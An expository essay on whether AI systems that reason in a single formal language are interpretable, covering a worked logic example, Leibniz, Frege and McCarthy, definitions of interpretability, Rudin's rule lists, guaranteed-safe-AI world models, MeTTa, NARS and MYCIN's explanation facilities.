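# One readable formal language as a route to interpretable AI reasoning, and its limits

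## Systems that reason in one formal language, and what it means to read them

Symbolic artificial intelligence represents knowledge as statements in a formal language and draws conclusions by applying fixed rules of inference to them. It was an early front-runner in AI, fell far behind neural networks in the early 2010s, and has returned since about 2021, mostly in combination with them. A common argument for symbolic systems is that they are more transparent than neural networks, because their contents resemble sentences rather than a very large collection of numbers. In Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, argues that people can understand symbolic AI, so it avoids the "black box" problem that makes neural networks hard to trust. Researchers call this inherent interpretability,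 meaning that people can understand a model by reading the model itself, without a separate explanation. How far this is true depends on what counts as reading and understanding, which is easier to examine first in a system small enough to read in full.

### A worked example

In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense in a single formal language. Scientific American gives three examples of its contents: every daughter is somebody's child, parents love their children, and people smile when they see someone they love. Here they are in a simplified notation rather than Cyc's own, with two facts about an invented family.

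```
R1   daughter(x, y) → child(x, y)
R2   child(x, y) → loves(y, x)
R3   loves(y, x) and sees(y, x) → smiles(y)
F1   daughter(Mia, Tom)
F2   sees(Tom, Mia)
```

Each line is a formula in a formal language, a notation with exact rules for which strings are well formed and what each one means. Under these rules, `daughter(Mia, Tom)` is a formula and `Tom Mia daughter(` is not. The words in front of the brackets are predicates, which stand for a property (`smiles`) or a relation (`daughter`). In `daughter(Mia, Tom)`, the first name is the daughter and the second is the parent. The letters x and y stand for anybody, and the arrow means "if the left side holds, so does the right". Together the five formulas make up the knowledge base.

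The system can't derive anything from these formulas until it has an inference rule, which allows it to write down a new formula given some old ones. One inference rule is enough here. The system replaces x and y with names, and if everything to the left of an arrow is then already in the knowledge base, it adds what is on the right.

| Step | New formula | Obtained from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `child(Mia, Tom)` | F1 and R1, with x = Mia and y = Tom |
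| 2 | `loves(Tom, Mia)` | step 1 and R2 |
| 3 | `smiles(Tom)` | step 2, F2 and R3 |

This record of which formulas the system used, and in which order, is a trace. Its appeal is that a sceptic can point at the line to blame. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, objects that not all people love their children and that seeing something you love does not always make you smile. The first complaint lands on R2 and the second on R3, and an engineer can amend either one and leave the other formulas alone. (The derivation itself is flawless throughout. It is the conclusion that may be false.)

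A small neural network can make the same decision. It has two inputs, a and b. Input a is 1 if Mia is Tom's daughter, input b is 1 if Tom sees her, and each is otherwise 0.

```
h1    = max(0,  0.9a + 1.1b − 1.2)
h2    = max(0, −0.7a + 0.4b + 0.2)
score = 2.5·h1 − 1.3·h2 − 0.8
```

A positive score means that Tom smiles. When a and b are both 1, h1 is 0.8, h2 is 0 and the score is 1.2. The other three combinations give negative scores, so the score is positive exactly when the rules yield `smiles(Tom)`, which a reader can check by hand. But no part of the network stands for love, so there is no obvious number to change for a father who does not love his daughter. With some patience, one can work out that h1 acts as "and" and that h2 never changes the answer, but nobody wrote these roles into the network. Such a system is called subsymbolic because its knowledge lies in numbers that have no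 individual stated meaning. This network has nine of them, while modern networks have millions or even trillions, and their inputs are more often pixels than yes-or-no facts.

A neuro-symbolic system divides the work between a neural network and symbolic rules. Suppose a network processes video of Tom's kitchen and adds `sees(Tom, Mia)` to the knowledge base when it detects the right pattern, and R1 to R3 are then applied as before. The trace looks the same, but F2 now depends on a network that nobody can read in the same way. The AI researcher Jiayuan Mao has built similar systems, in which a network recognises objects such as a red rubber ball and a green glass cube, and a symbolic algorithm then answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao chose this design because it needs less training data. A network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach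 99% accuracy on the task. The combined system needs a tenth as many, and still reaches 92% with a hundredth.

Other designs tie the two halves together more closely. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes DeepProbLog, a probabilistic logic programming language in which a neural network supplies the values of some predicates, and the logical structure around those predicates influences how the network trains. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that join symbols to deep networks. It counts 123 hybrids, 71 studies that feed symbolic knowledge into a network's training, and 79 that extract rules from a network after training.

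### Leibniz, Frege and McCarthy

The hope for such a language is much older than computers. In *The True Method*, a draft of about 1677 that Lloyd Strickland translated in 2021, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked why proof had flourished only in mathematics. He answered that mathematicians run their tests on characters rather than on the things themselves. To check that 1677 times 365 makes 612,105, they work on paper instead of laying out 365 heaps of 1677 stones. They might cast out nines, which means adding the digits of each factor until a single digit remains (3 and 5), multiplying these (15, which reduces to 6), and checking that the digits of the product also reduce to 6, as they do here. If people had characters that expressed all thoughts as exactly as numerals express numbers, they could check an argument in metaphysics or medicine the same way, and Leibniz would reply to anyone who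 doubted a result, "Let us calculate, Sir." People usually quote the slogan without the proviso that he says he always adds: calculation can settle only what reasoning can settle from the given facts.

Louis Couturat, in *The Logic of Leibniz* (English translation 2012), collects the passages in which Leibniz wanted reasoning to leave visible traces on paper for people to examine at leisure. Couturat also explains that a person who calculates must stop thinking about what the signs mean, because attention to the content could hide a gap in the form. Leibniz accepted this drawback. It matters for claims about readable machines, because a formal derivation is mechanically reliable when the procedure ignores what the symbols mean, but a person has to attend to their meaning to read it.

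Leibniz never finished the language. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), Gottlob Frege wrote that the plan was so gigantic that it had never got beyond preliminaries. He attempted something narrower, which was to find out how much of arithmetic follows from logic alone. He found ordinary language too imprecise to keep a long chain of inferences free of gaps, so he designed a notation to test each chain and expose every unnoticed assumption. To keep the steps plain, he allowed only one mode of inference. He also stopped analyzing statements into subject and predicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic* (2023) gives the example "hydrogen is lighter than carbon dioxide". One can treat "hydrogen" as a slot that "oxygen" or "nitrogen" could fill, and the rest as a function of whatever fills it, or make "carbon dioxide" the slot instead. `loves(Tom, Mia)` has the same structure.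 Historians still argue over how much of modern logic is Frege's own. Frege himself made modest claims for the notation. He compared it to a microscope and ordinary language to the eye, and said it was perfectly suited to certain scientific purposes and useless for all others.

John McCarthy (1960) proposed in *Programs with Common Sense* that a computer should reason in such a language about everyday matters. (He had presented the paper at a conference in Teddington, England, in November 1958.) Programs that proved theorems already existed, but they treated logic only as subject matter, and their methods for finding a proof were written in ordinary program code. McCarthy's "advice taker" would express as much of those methods as possible in sentences too. The paper's example is a trip to the airport. The premises include `at(I, desk)`, `at(desk, home)` and `at(car, home)`, a formula for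 the transitivity of `at` (if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z), and rules about where one can walk and drive. Eight derived formulas later, the program reaches `do(go(desk, car, walking))`, which triggers the action.

McCarthy wanted a program that people could improve by telling it things, with hardly any knowledge of its insides. Declarative sentences suit that purpose better than instructions because their meaning depends less on their order, and their effect depends less on the machine's previous state. McCarthy does not list transparency to a reader among the advantages, but readers also benefit, because if a formula means the same wherever it appears, a person can read it on its own.

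Even so, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the paper's first audience, misread one of its formulas. He took `at` to mean something like "in the immediate neighbourhood of" and pointed out that this relation is not transitive, since otherwise everything would be next to everything else. McCarthy replied that the symbol was only a "convenient mnemonic" for the relation between a place and a sub-place, and was not an attempt to capture the English word. Bar-Hillel's larger worry was how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that bear on a problem. McCarthy conceded, as Leibniz had, that nobody could guarantee the premises, and therefore the conclusions, even though the logic was meant to be faultless.

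Thirty years later, McCarthy's *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense* (1990) still described a store of general facts, usable by any program, as a goal. Existing systems did reason from logical sentences, but those sentences were true only within each program's narrow domain, and other programs usually could not use them.

### What "interpretable" can mean

Zachary Lipton (2016) complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished several meanings of the word.

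Simulatability is the strictest test. A person must be able to take the input and the whole model and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the output. Tom's five formulas and the nine-number network both pass. Passing depends on size, so Lipton denies that rule-based systems are intrinsically interpretable: an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) makes the same point about very large sets of simple rules, which no one can work through by thought alone. Lipton adds that a large model may need little work to produce any one answer. A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, may have a huge number of branches although any single case follows one short path, so a person might follow every answer they are shown without understanding the whole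 tree.

A model is decomposable if each part of it (each input, parameter and calculation) has its own intuitive explanation. The rules do well by this standard, but the small network fails because nobody can say what −0.7 stands for. Lipton warns against taking such explanations at face value. In a simple linear model, the weight on flu vaccination looks self-explanatory, yet it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

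According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is always decomposable too. This holds only if simulating a model means thinking about it as a whole, which demands much more of a reader than working through its arithmetic. If working through the arithmetic is enough, the nine-number network is a counterexample.

Lipton also discusses algorithmic transparency, which concerns the algorithm that trains the model. One can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution, but no comparable guarantee was available for deep networks. This sense of the term barely applies to a knowledge base written by hand, which involves no training. Later authors use the term more loosely. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), it means that the process from input to output is fully open to scrutiny. This sense matters for symbolic systems because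 the same facts can run under different procedures. McCarthy gave an example in 1990. A container is sterile if every bacterium in it is dead, anything in a hot container is hot, and a hot bacterium is dead. A program with these rules in Prolog, a programming language built on a restricted form of logic, goes through the bacteria one at a time. In full first-order logic, which allows general statements about all the members of a class, one can prove from the same facts that a hot container is sterile without listing the bacteria. The two sets of formulas have nearly the same meaning to a reader, who must also know the procedure to predict what the machine will do.

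### Five parts of the claim

"Symbolic AI is transparent" therefore bundles together several statements, any of which can fail while others hold.

1. People can read the notation. Someone who has learned the arrow, the brackets and the order of the names can put R2 into English.

2. The names mean what they seem to mean. If an engineer replaced `loves` with `p17` throughout, the derivation would go through unchanged, so the derivation cannot show that the symbol has anything to do with love. That connection between a symbol and the world is called grounding, and Bar-Hillel's trouble with `at` shows how easily a familiar word suggests the wrong one.

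3. The whole is short enough. Five formulas fit on an index card. Cyc now holds more than 25 million.

4. The formulas are what drives the behaviour. In the worked example they are: delete R2 and `smiles(Tom)` disappears. Put a camera and a network in front, and the network settles whether F2 is there to reason from. Where researchers extract rules from a trained network, the rules describe decisions that the network goes on making by other means.

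5. A reader can therefore predict or check the system. The "therefore" carries a lot of weight. Even if everything above it holds, somebody still has to work out what the formulas jointly imply, and whether people manage that is a question for experiments on people, which Stan and colleagues found to be scarce.

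## What one readable language lets people and tools do

People can benefit from a knowledge base without reading all of it. With Tom's five formulas, a person can ask why the system reached a conclusion, find out what else follows, change one formula and see what changes as a result, and have a separate program check the reasoning. The nine-number network makes the same decisions but properly supports only the checking, since anyone can redo its arithmetic. The case for symbolic systems rests largely on these four operations, and it is strongest when a single language supports all of them.

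### Four operations on a knowledge base

Working backwards through the trace shows which formulas support `smiles(Tom)`. It depends on all five, whereas `loves(Tom, Mia)` depends on only three (F1, R1 and R2). If Tom was actually looking at somebody else's daughter, F2 is false and `smiles(Tom)` loses its support, but `loves(Tom, Mia)` does not.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) works through a fuller version, in which a person sees their daughter take her first step. The machine starts by assuming that the person is not smiling. It then combines formulas two at a time until it derives both a statement and its negation, so it rejects the assumption and concludes that the person is smiling. It can use six general rules, one of which is that a first step is a significant accomplishment. The whole chain of steps is the answer to "why?" Because the rules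 are only usually true, Lenat and Marcus call the result an argument, not a proof.

Some systems list the inputs that support each answer. One is the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which is designed to reason with too little knowledge and computing time. In *DriftScript*, Brady (2026) tells a version of NARS that a robin is a kind of bird and a bird is a kind of animal, then asks whether a robin is a kind of animal. The answer includes a stamp, `[2,1]`, which identifies the two inputs used. Its confidence is 0.81, lower than the 0.9 of each input, because it rests on a chain of inference rather than direct evidence.

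A query concerns what the knowledge base implies, whether or not it contains the answer in so many words. Levesque and Brachman (1985), in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, give the standard definition:

KB ⊨ α if and only if every interpretation that satisfies all the formulas in KB also satisfies α.

An interpretation is, roughly, one way the world could be. If KB is Tom's original five formulas, the answer to `loves(Tom, Mia)` is yes, even though it is not one of the five, because Tom loves Mia in every world where all five are true. The answer to `loves(Mia, Tom)` is "unknown", because all five can be true whether or not Mia loves her father.

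For editing, Levesque and Brachman offer two small programs that print the colours of things and behave identically. One has a separate line for each object, which prints a ready-made sentence. The other has a general instruction for looking up a colour and printing it, and keeps the colours apart:

```
colour(snow, white)
colour(grass, green)
colour(sky, yellow)
```

The mistake about the sky is deliberate and shows that a system can be wrong and still have knowledge in the sense used here. Correcting it means changing one word in either program. The difference appears when something else depends on the colour. If the knowledge base also contains `paints(Ana, sky)` and a rule that painters need paint in the colour of whatever they paint, changing `yellow` to `blue` removes `needs(Ana, yellow)` and adds `needs(Ana, blue)`. Comparing the conclusions before and after shows everything the edit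 did. In the other program, "yellow" is part of a sentence to be printed, and no rule can use it.

Checking a trace is much simpler than producing one. For each step in Tom's trace, a program looks up the cited formulas, substitutes the stated names for x and y, confirms that everything left of the arrow is already in the trace, and compares the right-hand side with the new formula. Suppose a faulty reasoner cites step 1 and R2 for `loves(Mia, Tom)`. With x = Mia and y = Tom, R2 gives `loves(Tom, Mia)`, so the checker rejects the step. A short program can do this, and anyone who trusts that program need not trust the reasoner, however large or strange. The checker will still accept a false premise such as `colour(sky, yellow)`.

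Formal verification works on serious software. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, cites HACMS, a project of the American defence research agency DARPA. The project's formally verified components, including an operating system's core, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. But the work of proving software correct has scaled badly with the size of the system, and Ammann is betting that AI can now do that work.

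### One language or several

A system with several notations could also support all four operations, but people would have to trust every translation between notations. For example, one component might write `daughter(Mia, Tom)` with the daughter first, while another puts the parent first. Both conventions are valid, but a translator that copies the names in the same order makes Tom the daughter, and every later step still passes its checks. With one language, a formula means the same thing in every component, one checker covers every step, and no translator is needed.

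Translation from ordinary language is especially risky. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early large language model, to translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was whether the listener had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked nearly right, but it represented the date, instead of the listener, as touching the object. A more recent paper, *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026), describes a collection of reasoning problems translated into Narsese, the language of NARS. The collection includes a translation only if the reasoner runs it and reaches the known correct answer. This check removes many errors, though a mistranslation can still produce the right answer by chance.

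Translators between two formal languages are easier to test. A 1,941-line converter translates Brady's DriftScript, a more readable notation, into Narsese. Brady ran 12 programs in both forms, and the reasoner's output was byte-for-byte identical. This is good evidence that the converter works, but it doesn't prove that the converter is always right.

*The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies usually assemble AI systems from modules that different people designed separately, and that errors spread from one module to the next. Symbols with an unambiguous meaning make explicit what must pass between modules, but people often have to specify the symbols by hand.

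A system can also use a shared language to store what it learns alongside what people told it. In another of Brady's examples, the reasoner twice observes that it sees food, grabs, and then has food. It forms the rule `<(see_food &/ ^grab) =/> have_food>` itself, and when food appears again and having food is a goal, it grabs. The learned rule is in the same notation as everything else, so a person can query or correct it in the same way.

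*A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* extends the idea to people and neural networks, with logic as their shared language. A user might write a formula requiring that people with the same risk get the same outcome regardless of group, test a trained network against it, and then use it as a constraint in further training. The paper argues that the formulas should be about objects, shapes and colours, because a precise explanation in terms of pixel values would be too complicated to use.

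### What an expressive language costs

A single language must be able to express everything the system needs to know. Lenat and Marcus compare "Every Swede has a king" with "Every Swede has a mother". The grammar is the same, but all Swedes share one king and do not all share one mother. In logic, the first becomes "there is an x such that, for every Swede y, x is y's king", and the second becomes "for every Swede y, there is an x such that x is y's mother". A language without "there is" and "for every" cannot express the difference. People also put statements inside statements, as in "Ukraine hopes that the U.S. believes that Putin plans to...". Lenat and Marcus dismiss languages that leave out these features as "baby-talk".

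Levesque and Brachman explain why the extra expressive power makes reasoning harder. Much of that power comes from being able to leave things unsaid. First-order logic can state that Bill has a brother with no children without saying who the brother is, whereas a simple database would need a name. The reasoner then has to allow for every way of filling the gap. Determining whether a knowledge base implies a formula is undecidable in full first-order logic, which means that no program can do it correctly in every case. Without "there is" and "for every", a program can always find the answer eventually, but the problem is co-NP-complete, and computer scientists strongly believe that no program can solve every case of such a problem in a reasonable time. A better algorithm would not remove these limits, because they belong to the problem itself.

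A small addition to a language can determine whether a program can reason in it efficiently. *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages* (Brachman and Levesque, 1984) studies a language for describing kinds of things. For example, `(AND person (ALL child doctor))` describes a person whose children are all doctors. The task is to decide whether everything that fits one description must also fit another. In the smaller version of the language, a program can do this by comparing the descriptions piece by piece, in time that grows with the square of their length.

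They then added one operator, which restricts a relation so that a description can refer to a person's rich children. If all of a person's children are rich and all of that person's rich children are doctors, then all of the children must be doctors, though neither part of the description implies this alone. The program now has to combine parts of a description, and Brachman and Levesque proved that the general problem becomes co-NP-complete. They called this a "computational cliff". Designers cannot rely on intuition to predict such cliffs. Two other additions, which make it possible to describe a person with at least two grandchildren, looked more likely to cause one but did not.

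These results concern the worst case, and how much that matters depends on the use. A mathematician may be content to wait months for a proof, but a robot that has to find out whether it is raining before it goes outside needs an answer much sooner. A program can give up after a set time, but "unknown" may then mean only that the time ran out. Another remedy is to restrict the language, but Doyle and Patil objected in 1991 that restricted languages are often too limited for practical applications. Cyc kept an expressive language but does most of its reasoning in faster, specialised notations, and Lenat and Marcus now describe the original assumption of a single representation as a "trap".

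The four operations are not equally difficult. Once a trace exists, a program can list its formulas and check each step quickly, even in an undecidable language. Queries are harder, especially those about formulas that do not follow, because the search for a proof may then never end. Editing is hard for the same reason, since a complete account of what an edit changes requires knowing which formulas followed before it and which follow after it.

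### The argument for explicit knowledge

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for readable models in a narrower setting, where a model learns from data to make one kind of prediction. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to using an unreadable model and building a second one to explain it. If the second model matched the first completely, the first would be unnecessary, and if it matches only 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

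An explanation can also match a model's predictions but give the wrong reasons for them. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The simple model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

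Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules and a default, which a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

```
if       age 18–20 and male                 → arrest
else if  age 21–23 and 2–3 prior offences   → arrest
else if  more than 3 prior offences         → arrest
else                                        → no arrest
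```

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is about as accurate as the list on the same data. Anyone can see that the list ignores how serious the current charge is. COMPAS ignores it too, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. Anyone can also see that the list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a woman of the same age and record, and can argue about whether a court should use such a rule.

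CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, though CORELS solved this one in under a minute. Rudin considers such effort worthwhile when a flawed model could keep someone in prison. She also suggests a possible law that would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists.

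This is strong evidence that accuracy doesn't always require opacity. But it comes mainly from problems where people already understand the inputs, such as age and number of arrests, and the output is one prediction. Rudin grants that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision. A general store of knowledge has to supply its own concepts and answer questions that nobody foresaw, so the success of a four-line list is only weak evidence that such a store can work.

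Lenat and Marcus want a general store of knowledge. They list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI should have, starting with explanation. Someone who keeps asking "Why is that?" should eventually reach basic facts, each with a known source. The chatbots of 2023 did badly by this standard. When a physician asked ChatGPT for a reference, it cited a nonexistent paper, with a real journal's name and the surnames of people who had published there.

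Lenat and Marcus's most persuasive example comes from a project with the Cleveland Clinic. Statistical analysis of patients' genomes produced many correlations between mutations and diseases, most of them noise. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each one. One chain led from a mutation, through a protein and the reaction it catalysed, to early osteoporosis about ten steps later. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records. A bare correlation has no intermediate steps to test. The example shows a good way to use a trace, but Lenat and Marcus do not report how many chains survived such tests.

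Readable formulas also don't help people who aren't allowed to see them. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) notes that Cyc is closed and proprietary, and suggests this may be why it had little influence outside the company. Rudin makes a similar point about COMPAS, which would apparently be quite easy to interpret if its owner published it.

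### World models that people can audit

Proposals for guaranteed safe AI put the readable part outside the AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes surrounding the system with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or a weaker numerical guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, but people must be able to trust the world model, so ideally they can read it.

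Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a world model from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, where the specification covers every possible world, so no model is needed. Level 1 is a black-box simulator trained on data. At level 3, human experts fully audit a set of causal models, which machine learning may have helped to write. Level 4 requires formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.

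Any error in the world model weakens the guarantee, and Dalrymple and colleagues show by how much in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe according to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate of one in a thousand over a thousand steps, this bound is about 37%.

People are the hardest thing to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They concede that this tradeoff may be fundamental. They suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the plan to be safe for all of them. This keeps the model readable, but if the range is very wide, the verifier might not be able to approve any useful plan.

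*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should build the readable part themselves, by learning a predictive model and a symbolic abstraction of it together as they act. The largest practical effort in this area is Safeguarded AI, which Ammann now directs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped investing in specialised AI systems and put more into the mathematical toolkit because general-purpose models had improved so fast. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

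Ammann is cautious about using one language, because engineers already describe systems with differential equations, Petri nets (diagrams of processes that run side by side) and many other notations, and committing to any one would limit what the toolkit could cover. The plan is to build a common foundation in which people can express and combine all of these. AI agents will be its heaviest users, so it will store programs and proofs as structured objects rather than text. People will mainly audit the specifications and assumptions, because a checker can handle the rest. They will have far less to read than the original claim about transparent reasoning would require.

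### MeTTa and Narsese

OpenCog Hyperon is a software framework whose developers hope to reach human-level AI and go beyond it. It comes closer than most projects to using one language throughout. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, describe its language, MeTTa, in which facts, rules of inference and programs are all expressions in the same store, called the Atomspace. An earlier paper, *Reflective Metagraph Rewriting as a Foundation for an AGI "Language of Thought"* (2021), presents MeTTa as the system's lowest-level language of thought. In MeTTa, the two facts about Tom's family and a query could look like this:

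```
(daughter Mia Tom)
(sees Tom Mia)
! (match &self (daughter $x Tom) (parent Tom $x))
```

The first two lines go into the store. The last line searches the store for anything that fits the pattern `(daughter $x Tom)`, where `$x` is a blank, and returns `(parent Tom Mia)`.

Goertzel and colleagues want all knowledge, including the rules of reasoning, to be "introspectable and rewritable". Like McCarthy, they object to leaving the procedures in ordinary program code, which the system cannot reason about. They mainly want the system to be able to examine and improve itself, and human readers benefit only indirectly. Self-rewriting may even make the system harder for people to check, because an audit of its rules can become outdated when the system changes them.

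MeTTa can also use data and code that it does not fully describe by wrapping them in a symbol called a "grounded atom". Such an atom could wrap a neural network. `match` is itself a grounded atom, so readers have to look outside MeTTa to see exactly how the search works. In 2023 Hyperon was still under construction, and the paper presents a design and a roadmap without testing whether people find the result transparent.

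NARS remains in active use, with new software and the Narsese benchmark both appearing in April 2026. Its language, Narsese, has exact rules, and every statement has one number for how often it holds and another for how strong the evidence is. But Brady finds Narsese so dense that it discourages newcomers and makes mistakes slower to find. The formulas also do not determine what the system will do. Brady warns that whether it completes a plan of several steps depends on its limited number of reasoning cycles, which concepts have priority at the time, and how confident it must be before it acts.

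DriftScript replaces Narsese's symbols with English keywords, so `<robin --> bird>.` becomes `(believe (inherit "robin" "bird"))`. Across 15 sample programs, Brady counted 36% fewer symbol characters and 8 different symbols instead of 20, although the text was 68% longer. The evaluation included no readers, and Brady says the figures describe the notation and do not measure mental effort.

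## What a trace of the reasoning leaves out

Tom's trace was short partly because the example contained only the formulas it needed. A working system may have hundreds of rules, most of them irrelevant to a given case, and it often lacks a fact that only a person can supply. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics, was one such system. Its builders planned from the start for it to explain its advice.

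### "Why" and "how" in MYCIN

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could conclude something about the organism's identity and tried them one by one. If a rule depended on something not yet known, finding that out became a new goal, and so on down until the program had to ask the physician. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, follow a consultation in which question 15 is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The chain of goals at that moment was:

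```
goal       identity of the organism
              ↑ Rule 3
subgoal    category of the organism
              ↑ Rule 37
question   did the patient catch the infection in hospital?
```

When a physician typed WHY instead of answering a question, MYCIN displayed the next level up in its reasoning. This showed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, and it included Rule 37, with the conditions already established listed separately from those still open. The organism was known to be a gram-negative rod (classified by its shape and reaction to a laboratory stain) that could grow with or without oxygen. If the patient had also caught it outside hospital, there was "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8, where 1 is certain) that it belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Typing WHY again displayed the level above that, which was Rule 3 and the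 goal of determining the organism's identity.

The HOW command traced a conclusion back to the rules and data behind it. When the physician asked how MYCIN knew about the oxygen, it cited Rule 27, which had given 0.8 to that answer and 0.2 to an alternative. Asked how it knew the result of the stain, it displayed "You said so" and the number of the question. Anyone who kept typing HOW would eventually reach something that a person had entered.

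Two design decisions made this possible. MYCIN's programmers built every rule from a library of 60 basic components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English, even a new one. The program also kept a "history tree", which listed every goal, the rules it had tried for it, and the reason for each failure.

Scott and colleagues did not try to have MYCIN read its rule interpreter, the ordinary program code that decided what to try next. They wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built the necessary facts about the interpreter into those routines. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN would have kept giving fluent explanations of a procedure it no longer followed.

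### Reasons that nobody wrote down

MYCIN's rules came from experts and read more or less like English, so they looked like good material for teaching medical students. William Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, describes what happened when GUIDON, a tutoring program, used them. One rule was that a patient under 8 years old should not get tetracycline, an antibiotic. The drug is deposited in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN did not contain this information. The program could print the rule but could not explain to a student why it was right.

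Clancey joined the project in January 1975, and by April he had written an essay on why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that the words were all familiar but the rule still made no sense. (The version of the rule quoted there gives the age as 7.) Wallis and Shortliffe mention another rule, for giving carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, that omits the fact that the two antibiotics reinforce each other against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

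In ordinary cases the omission does no harm, because the steps from a patient's young age to a different prescription are the same every time. Clancey found that physicians often followed rules they believed but could not justify. But the reason for a rule matters in unusual cases. A physician who knows that the rule against tetracycline exists to protect children's teeth can decide to break it when an infection might kill the child, while MYCIN had no basis for such a decision.

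Clancey concedes that there is no natural limit to how much of the reason a system should contain, since an account of how the drug binds to bone soon turns into chemical bonding theory. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. If so, no trace can contain the whole reason, and whether it contains enough depends on what its readers already know. By 1993 Clancey had gone further and held that a system is a "glass box" only in relation to the practices of the people who use it.

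The rules also hid something that did affect MYCIN's behaviour. Here is Rule 535, slightly shortened:

```
IF    1  the infection is meningitis
      2  the evidence is only circumstantial
      3  the meningitis is bacterial
      4  the patient is over 17
      5  the patient is an alcoholic
THEN  the cause may be Diplococcus pneumoniae (0.3) or E. coli (0.2)
```

The order of the five conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN worked through them from the top, so the order determined which questions it asked. Condition 4 comes before condition 5 so that MYCIN wouldn't ask whether a child was an alcoholic, a purpose that has nothing to do with bacteria. A student who read the rule literally could easily conclude that drinking leads to this kind of meningitis only in adults.

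Conditions 1 to 3 also set the order of the diagnosis. Because many rules began with them, MYCIN first established whether there was an infection, then whether it was meningitis, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. This order is sensible, but it existed only in the arrangement of the conditions. Clancey had to reconstruct it by drawing diagrams, and MYCIN could not explain why it looked into meningitis before bacteria.

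Some of the order in MYCIN's reasoning had no medical meaning. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Alcoholism came up before steroids only because Rule 535 was entered before Rule 543, the steroid rule. In the transcript of a consultation, this accidental order looks the same as deliberate order. McCarthy had recommended declarative sentences partly because their meaning depends so little on their order. MYCIN's rules looked like such sentences, but the people who wrote them were also writing a program, in which the order of the rules affected what happened.

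### NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN

Randall Davis, another member of the MYCIN group, had already tried writing the order down in "meta-rules" that determined which rules to try first. One of them applied to pelvic abscesses and put rules about Enterobacteriaceae ahead of rules about gram-positive rods. A reader could see the order but not the principle behind it, which is to consider common causes first.

Clancey rebuilt the knowledge base as NEOMYCIN, which stores the principle separately from the medical knowledge. One of its meta-rules, to pursue unusual causes if there are any, contains no medical terms. The medical knowledge is in a hierarchy of diseases with labels such as "unusual causes". If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks under that label, finds gram-negative rods, Enterobacteriaceae and *Listeria*, and investigates each. This meta-rule comes after the one for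 common causes, and NEOMYCIN marks that order as significant, so a reader need not guess whether it matters.

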